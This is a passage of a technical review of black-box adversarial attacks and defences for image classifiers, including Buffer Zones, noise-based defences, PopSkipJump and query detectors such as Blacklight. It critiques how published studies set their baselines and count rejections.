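Buffer Zones and Odds can reject an image instead of giving it a class. Mahmood and colleagues count a rejection as a success if the image is adversarial and as an error if it is unaltered. The other seven defences succeed only if they give an adversarial image its correct class. Whether a rejection is good enough depends on the system. A website can safely refuse a suspicious upload, but a car that rejects its picture of a stop sign still hasn't detected that it should stop. The study doesn't report how many of the 926 images that Buffer Zones withstood were labelled correctly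 and how many were rejected.

Rejection also weakened the attack. Mahmood and colleagues left rejected images out of the surrogate's training data, because including them would have required changes to the untargeted attack. They leave open whether an attacker could use these images. Against the eight-network version of Buffer Zones, the defence with the best score, the attacker who queried the defence succeeded on 8.0% of Fashion-MNIST images, while the supposedly weaker attacker who never queried it succeeded on 9.7%.

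A fairer baseline for Buffer Zones is an undefended network that can also reject images. *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the Buffer Zones paper, includes two such models. One is the ordinary ResNet56, which rejects any image whose highest score is below 0.99. The other combines an ordinary ResNet56 with a VGG16 and rejects any image they classify differently. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, calculated from the published δ values. The last column gives each model's accuracy under HopSkipJump or RayS, whichever is lower.

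| Model | Clean accuracy | Surrogate-based attack | HopSkipJump or RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Undefended, rejects scores below 0.99 | 78.8% | 70.3% | 0% |
| Two ordinary networks that must agree | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Buffer Zones, 2 networks | 85.1% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Buffer Zones, 8 networks | 75.7% | 70.1% | 29.5% |
| Buffer Zones, random 6 of 8 networks | 77.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
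| ADP | 94.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.2% | 57.7% | 39.1% |

Under the surrogate-based attack, the ordinary network with a confidence threshold does as well as Buffer Zones with eight networks and has higher clean accuracy. Two ordinary networks that must agree gain 29.5 points over the undefended network, about three quarters of the 39.9 points gained by Buffer Zones with two networks. Much of the apparent benefit of Buffer Zones on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from rejecting images rather than from its secret image transformations.

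The transformations help more on Fashion-MNIST, where the network with a confidence threshold kept 42.3% accuracy under the surrogate-based attack and Buffer Zones with eight networks kept 70.5%.

### Decision-based attacks change the ranking

The 2019 paper by Mahmood and colleagues left out decision-based attacks on the grounds that they needed more queries and computation and performed worse than surrogate-based ones. The tests in *Besting the Black-Box* contradict this. With the same perturbation limit of 0.05, HopSkipJump and RayS cut the accuracy of Buffer Zones with two networks from 64.0% to zero and that of the confidence threshold from 70.3% to zero, erasing the gains these defences had shown on CIFAR-10.

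Buffer Zones with eight networks did better because one perturbation has to make all eight assign the same wrong class, even though each receives its own version of the image. It kept 29.5% accuracy, but the adversarially trained network kept 39.1% with almost the same clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the two were closer, at 69.2% and 77.3%.

The choice of decision-based attack also matters. On CIFAR-10, Buffer Zones with eight networks stayed correct under HopSkipJump on 39% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack, and under RayS on 60%. RayS was the stronger attack in Chen and Gu's tests. Here it had 10,000 queries per image, while HopSkipJump had a variable budget, so the difference may come from the number of queries. A tester who ran only RayS would have reported an accuracy of 45.4% for the defence.

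A version of Buffer Zones that picks six of its eight networks at random for each query has the highest accuracy in the table, 67.6%. HopSkipJump found images that made eight Buffer Zones networks all agree on a wrong class. If this version uses the same eight, 67.6% can't be a true measure of its robustness, because any six of them would make the same mistake on those images. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to random answers that disturb the attack's estimates.

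*Besting the Black-Box* covers only four of the nine defences: Buffer Zones, ADP, BaRT and Odds. Its surrogate-based results for them match those in *Beware the Black-Box*, so they are not an independent replication. Mahmood and colleagues didn't run HopSkipJump or RayS on BaRT and Odds because the queries for each image must run one after another, and they estimated the tests would take weeks. Odds, for example, evaluates 256 noisy copies of each image, so 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images would require 2.56 billion evaluations. In the two studies, only Buffer Zones and ADP have results against attackers who search for the decision boundary.

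## Defences that randomise answers or reject queries

Mahmood and colleagues left HopSkipJump and RayS out of their study of nine defences because randomised answers disrupt these attacks. BaRT and Odds give randomised answers as a side effect of how they process images. Other defences deliberately add noise to disrupt the attacker's search, and query detectors reject images that look like part of an attack. Most of these defences work with an existing network, so a tester can get a perfectly matched undefended baseline by switching the defence off.

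### Why random answers disturb a boundary search

Suppose a classifier takes a single number, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and returns "cat" if the result is below 0.5 and "dog" if it is above. An input of 0.45 gets "dog" only 0.6% of the time, but an input of 0.49 gets it 31% of the time, and at 0.5 the two labels are equally likely. The answers are least reliable near the boundary, where a decision-based attacker has to send queries.

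Binary search is unreliable when some answers are wrong, because each step permanently discards half of the interval. If a wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half that contains the boundary, later steps can't recover it.

In an idealised case, each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.3. A ten-step search then gets only correct answers with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The attacker can submit each image nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong 9.9% of the time. All ten majority answers are then correct about 35% of the time, but the search takes 90 queries instead of 10. Getting all ten correct at least 95% of the time takes 39 answers per step, or 390 queries.

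In practice, errors are rare in the first steps of the search, which are far from the boundary. They are common in the last steps, but there they shift the result only slightly. A noisy search therefore often ends fairly close to the boundary, but not as close as HopSkipJump requires.

Noise disrupts HopSkipJump's probes even more. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1 from the original, a probe typically moves the image only about 1/170,000 across the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every pixel value moves it about 0.02 along the same direction, or 3,400 times as far. With this noise, a probe that would otherwise always get a wrong label gets one only about 50.01% of the time.

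### An attack built for noisy answers

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with randomised answers. It replaces the binary search with a statistical one, which assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the original image and a misclassified one. The search estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the rate of random errors. After each answer, it updates these estimates and picks the most informative next query. It never permanently rules out part of the line, so later answers can correct a wrong one.

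PopSkipJump's probes for CIFAR-10 are also about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's and typically move the image by 1/100 of its distance from the original. In the example above, a probe of this length gets the expected label about 69% of the time. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that probes this long hardly changed HopSkipJump's results on networks without noise.

Finally, the attack calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the boundary's normal as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If every answer flips with probability ε, the number of probes grows by a factor of

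1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This factor is 1.23 when 5% of answers flip and 6.25 when 30% do.

In one test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced some of the labels returned by an MNIST network with random wrong ones. With 5% of labels replaced, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was almost four times as large as without noise, and with 10% it was six times as large. Taking a majority vote over three answers kept the median close to its noise-free value at 5% but not at 10%. PopSkipJump's median perturbation didn't change.

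Randomised answers probably harm HopSkipJump mostly through its binary search. On an MNIST image, the ℓ2 search takes about 15 steps, and if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 15 are right only 46% of the time. The gradient estimate needs only 23% more probes to offset the same noise.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested PopSkipJump on several published defences: dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), Gaussian noise, and random cropping and resizing. On 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the randomness. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness.

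That conclusion concerns where the boundary lies and doesn't account for how many queries it takes to find it. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries per image, so the same noise may still protect against an attacker limited to 10,000.

### HopSkipJump against region-based classification

Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around the image, labels each one with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Chen and colleagues attacked this defence on MNIST and found that HopSkipJump became unstable because its binary search couldn't locate the decision boundary. They therefore stopped the search once the interval had shrunk to 1% of its original length, which takes 7 halvings instead of the usual 15 or more. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 82% of the images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and on 93% at an ℓ2 limit of 3.0.

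Chen and colleagues give no success rate for an undefended network under the same conditions. The median perturbations on their undefended MNIST network imply only that the rate was above 50%. At most, if the rate was 100%, the defence would have saved 18% of the images under the ℓ∞ limit and 7% under the ℓ2 limit. As another rough comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded on 91% of images against the distilled MNIST network, which doesn't use randomness, with the same ℓ2 limit and number of queries.

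The attack adapted to the noise only by changing the threshold, and it didn't repeat any queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it still did about as well as a white-box attack designed for randomised defences. This comparison doesn't include how much the defence lowers clean accuracy.

### Random Noise Defense

A simpler defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that the defence's strength depends on how large the noise is relative to the attacker's probes, which fits the probe calculation above. But their theorem on attacks that search at random gives only an upper limit on how often noise reverses the result of an attacker's comparison, so it can't guarantee any protection. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees scores,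 so the evidence for decision-based attacks comes from experiments.

They ran four such attacks on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with an ℓ∞ limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. The table converts the attacks' failure rates to accuracy under attack, assuming the rates cover only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Undefended | With noise | Accuracy gain |
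|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 2.7% | 87.5% | 84.8 points |
| HopSkipJump | 0.2% | 58.3% | 58.1 points |
| Sign Flip | 0% | 50.5% | 50.5 points |
| RayS | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7 points |

All four attacks work on the undefended network, so the true gain is at most 19.7 points, the smallest in the table, apart from sampling error. RayS may be less affected by noise because it compares large changes to the image instead of relying on tiny probes.

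The pattern was similar on an undefended ImageNet Inception-v3. The noise cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 85.0% to 12.1%, but it cut RayS's only from 93.3% to 67.4%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the same noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

A network trained on noisy images tolerates more noise. After such training, Qin and colleagues could raise the noise's standard deviation to 0.05 and keep a clean accuracy of 92.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under RayS was about 52% with the noise and only about 3% when they switched it off, so the protection came almost entirely from the noise rather than the extra training.

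None of the decision-based attacks in these tests accounted for noise. Qin and colleagues tried averaging repeated answers only with score-based attacks. For one of these, NES, averaging five answers per query lowered the failure rate from 48.4% to 36.1%, and averaging twenty lowered it to 32.7%. They conclude that averaging more answers has little further effect.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, found that the noise defence became considerably weaker against Square Attack, which also uses scores, when the attacker averaged 50 answers instead of 10. Random cropping and random rotation held up better. With 50 answers, rotation left a ResNet-18 with 4.6 points more accuracy than noise did. A test that stops at ten repeats may therefore understate the differences between these defences.

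### Noise for uncertain images only

Adding noise to every image lowers accuracy on clean images, although an attacker needs accurate answers mainly near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues suggested that decision-based attacks might fail if a classifier answered "unknown" whenever its confidence was low. However, the network with a confidence threshold in *Besting the Black-Box* showed that rejection alone was not enough.

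*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) introduces Boundary Defense, which answers every query but adds random noise to the scores when the highest one is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.7, it fell from 100% to 7% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

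The undefended figure of 100% is not very informative, because these success rates have no perturbation limit. A targeted decision-based attack starts from an image that already has the target label, so on an undefended network it counts as successful before it has reduced the perturbation at all. Aithal and Li also list seven leading defended models from RobustBench. HopSkipJump has a 100% success rate against six of them, and they give no figure for the seventh. These models resist small perturbations, but a success rate without a perturbation limit doesn't measure that resistance. The rates for Boundary Defense therefore can't be converted to accuracy under attack.

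The defence also doesn't move the underlying boundary. The noise has the same distribution for every class, so the class with the highest score remains the most likely answer. An attacker could in principle recover that class by repeating queries, though this might take a great many of them. Aithal and Li's adaptive tests didn't include repeated queries. They varied the step size and raised the query budget from ten thousand to as many as ten billion. The attacks must have stopped long before using such a budget, because at a thousand queries per second, ten billion queries for each of 100 images would take more than 30 years.

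### The low-confidence method

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) applies an existing defence only when the network's confidence is below a threshold. At the boundary, two classes tie and neither can score above 0.5, so a boundary search has to pass through low-confidence images. Few ordinary images fall in this region. On CIFAR-10, about 90% of the correctly labelled test images had a confidence above 0.9.

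They combined the method with random noise and random cropping and attacked it with PopSkipJump. They also combined it with JPEG compression and attacked that with SurFree. JPEG compression gives the same answer every time, so they never tested SurFree against random answers. Each test used 100 images that the undefended network labelled correctly. The attacks had 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

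Zimmer and colleagues report improvements of up to 9 points against PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, up to 20 points on CIFAR-100, and up to 34 points against SurFree. Their full results suggest that these improvements aren't all measured from the same baseline.

| Reported gain | Settings that match it | Accuracy before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, CIFAR-10 | Noise only at low confidence, compared with noise on every image | 53% → 62% | 94% → 94% |
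| 20 points, CIFAR-100 | Cropping at low confidence, compared with no defence | 17% → 37% | 60% → 58% |
| 34 points, CIFAR-10 | JPEG at low confidence, compared with no defence | 21% → 55% | 95% → 95% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 47% under PopSkipJump in the noise tests, so the first gain is 15 points when measured from that score. The accuracies under attack cover only images that the undefended network labelled correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy is 60%, a gain of 20 points on those images equals about 12 points over the whole test set.

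An undefended accuracy of 47% is implausibly high for such a generous limit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation on undefended CIFAR-10 networks was about 0.13 after 20,000 queries. PopSkipJump can return an image that is very close to the boundary but that the network still labels correctly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected for this by using the network's true probabilities to move each image onto the boundary before measuring its distance from the original. Zimmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network mislabels the returned image, which may explain many of the failures.

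On ImageNet, the undefended network had 97% accuracy under PopSkipJump, so the attack barely worked. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image lowered accuracy to 91%. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that with a thousand classes, random noise alone can push an image into the wrong class. Without the undefended figure, 91% would look like an excellent result for the defence.

The SurFree accuracies were each measured on 100 images, so they have a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Zimmer and colleagues tried 77 combinations of threshold and JPEG quality on CIFAR-10, and the best of these results will tend to overstate the defence's accuracy under attack. At a threshold of 0.5, reducing the JPEG quality from 60 to 50 raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 55%, and reducing the quality further to 25 lowered accuracy to 30%. Clean accuracy stayed at 95% throughout.

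Zimmer and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 91%. Under PopSkipJump it scored 83%, compared with 43% for their method with cropping at about the same clean accuracy. Under SurFree it scored 76%, compared with 84% for their method with JPEG compression.

These results also roughly show how well noise protects against an attack that expects it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gained 58.1 points under HopSkipJump in Qin and colleagues' tests, while the same amount on every image gained 6 points under PopSkipJump in Zimmer and colleagues' tests. The difference can't be attributed to the attack alone, because the networks and limits differ and PopSkipJump's weak result on the undefended network leaves less room for a gain.

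### One draw or many

When a model answers at random, "still labelled correctly" can mean several things. Suppose an attack returns an altered image that gets a wrong label 30% of the time:

- With a single draw, the model is right with probability 0.7, so over many such images its accuracy is 70%.
- If the attacker can resubmit the image ten times and needs only one wrong answer, the model holds out 2.8% of the time.
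- By majority vote over many draws, the model is right, and the attack has failed.

How to score an attack on a randomised defence depends on the system. For a content filter that lets users upload the same picture again, the test should allow repeated attempts. A single draw suits a system that acts on its first answer and allows no retries. A majority vote over many draws shows whether the defence has moved the decision boundary. Clean accuracy should be measured the same way, because a randomised model can also mislabel an ordinary image on one draw and label it correctly on the next.

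Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that single-draw accuracy is a poor way to compare attacks across noise levels. Two models may share the same majority-vote boundary, but if one gives the majority label 95% of the time and the other 60%, their accuracies differ before any attack begins. They recommend using the median distance to the majority-vote boundary instead. This distance measures the boundary's position well, but the operator of a service that returns one answer per image still needs to know its single-draw accuracy.

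The tester should also rerun the defence on the final image with new randomness, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label may have got that label by chance. If a harmless image gets a wrong label once in a thousand times, an attacker who submits 10,000 such images will almost certainly see at least one wrong label. Counting that label as a success makes the defence look worse than it is, and 100 reruns on the same image would expose the error.

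Every repeated query counts towards the query budget. With 10,000 queries and nine per image, an attacker can test only 1,111 different images. An attacker on the undefended network has no reason to repeat queries and can test 10,000. Both attackers should have the same budget, because making an attacker use queries on repeats is part of how the noise protects the model. If the attacker gets 90,000 queries against the noisy model, the attacker on the undefended network should get 90,000 too. Results at several budgets would show whether the gain from the noise lasts or disappears as the attacker uses more queries.

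### Detecting an attack from its queries

Decision-based attacks submit long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A query detector stores a compact description of each incoming image and flags new images that are too similar to earlier ones.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) represents each image by a small set of hashes, short codes computed from its pixel values. A slight change to the image leaves most of the codes unchanged, so the detector only has to count matching codes. It flagged most attacks within 2 to 6 queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, just under 40 queries on average, because it starts from a different image. Without a defence, such attacks often have a 100% success rate, but this fell to 0% when Blacklight rejected every query it flagged.

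Li and colleagues measure detection in two ways. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks the detector detects before they succeed, and query coverage is the share of an attack's queries it flags. A detector can detect every attack and still stop none if the attacker continues from another account. An earlier detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, and 78% to 100% of persistent attackers succeeded. Blacklight flagged over 90% of queries for every attack except the Boundary Attack.

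Later attacks that took detection into account defeated Blacklight and several similar systems. Researchers then built three newer detectors, AdvQDet, GWAD and QPA, and reported that even the strongest of these attacks never succeeded against them. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims and found all three detectors vulnerable under ℓ∞ limits, which the original tests of GWAD and QPA had largely left out.

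AdvQDet was the hardest to defeat. The success rate against it was 39% at the limit of 0.05 used in its original evaluation, 54% at 0.07 and 75.5% at 0.09. The 75.5% figure comes from a test with 22 restarts, in which an image counted as defeated if any run succeeded.

These results refute the claim of complete protection, but they don't show that the detector is useless. At the original limit, the attack still failed on 61% of the images. Square Attack, on which Ali and colleagues based their attack, would probably succeed on nearly every image against the same network without the detector, given plenty of queries. Their attacker saw scores, so the success rates don't apply directly to an attacker who sees only labels.

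### Rejections, false alarms and accounts

Detectors can reject an image instead of labelling it, so the accuracy figure depends on how the tester counts rejections. Suppose a defended model labels 300 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, mislabels 200 and rejects 500, while the undefended model has 5% accuracy under the same attack.

| Rejected images count as | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy gain |
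|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30% | 25 points |
| Left out | 60% | 55 points |
| Correct | 80% | 75 points |

All three gains are for the same model. As with Buffer Zones, counting rejections as correct makes sense only where a refusal is safe. Reporting the three outcomes separately lets readers decide how to count rejections.

When a defence rejects queries, false alarms harm ordinary users much as lost clean accuracy would. Ordinary users, like attackers, sometimes submit near-duplicates, such as video frames or repeated uploads of the same photograph. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images, clean accuracy hardly changes, but a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day refuses 1,000 of them. If one flag is enough to ban an account, a user who submits 100 images has a 9.5% chance of being banned.

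Standard test sets may not reveal this problem because they contain few near-duplicates. When AdvQDet flags an image, it returns the label it stored for the most similar earlier image instead of rejecting the query, so a false alarm can give a user the label of somebody else's picture. Ali and colleagues point out that AdvQDet's designers never measured how often this happens.

An attacker's losses depend on query coverage and on what happens after a flag. If an attack needs 5,000 queries and the attacker loses an account with every flag, a detector with 90% coverage uses up 4,500 accounts, and one with 2% coverage uses up 100. If flags only lead to rejections, the attacker loses queries but no accounts. The losses also depend on how long the detector stores queries. Li and colleagues expect operators to clear them every day or two, and QPA does so every 24 hours, so a test should state how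 long queries are stored and whether all accounts share the same store.

### Baselines for a query detector

A detector doesn't change the network's decision boundary, so a finished adversarial example that doesn't resemble any stored image gets the same label with or without the detector. The same is true of images made on a surrogate model without querying the target, and Li and colleagues recommend adding a separate defence against those.

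The undefended network is still the right comparison, but the attack needs to be run on it twice. The first run gives the attacker the full query budget, to test whether the attack works at all. HopSkipJump often fails this test on ImageNet.

The second run stops after about as many queries as the detector lets through. If a detector cuts every attacker off after ten queries, an attack that succeeds within ten will still work. DPAttack did so on 37% of the images against an undefended ResNet-50. The difference between the two runs estimates what the detector can achieve by cutting the attack short. If the test against the detector includes restarts, both baseline runs need the same number of restarts, because each one gives the attacker another chance of an early success.

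Testers can't measure the false-alarm rate, the query coverage or the number of accounts an attacker loses on an undefended network, because it never flags anything. To measure the false-alarm rate, they need a realistic stream of ordinary queries that includes near-duplicates. To measure the other two, they need to attack the detector itself and state what happens after a flag.

Ali and colleagues added random cropping to the detectors and reduced the attack's success rate by up to 26.5%. To find out how much each part of a combined defence like this contributes, a tester has to run the attack on the network with no defence, with only cropping, with only the detector, and with both.
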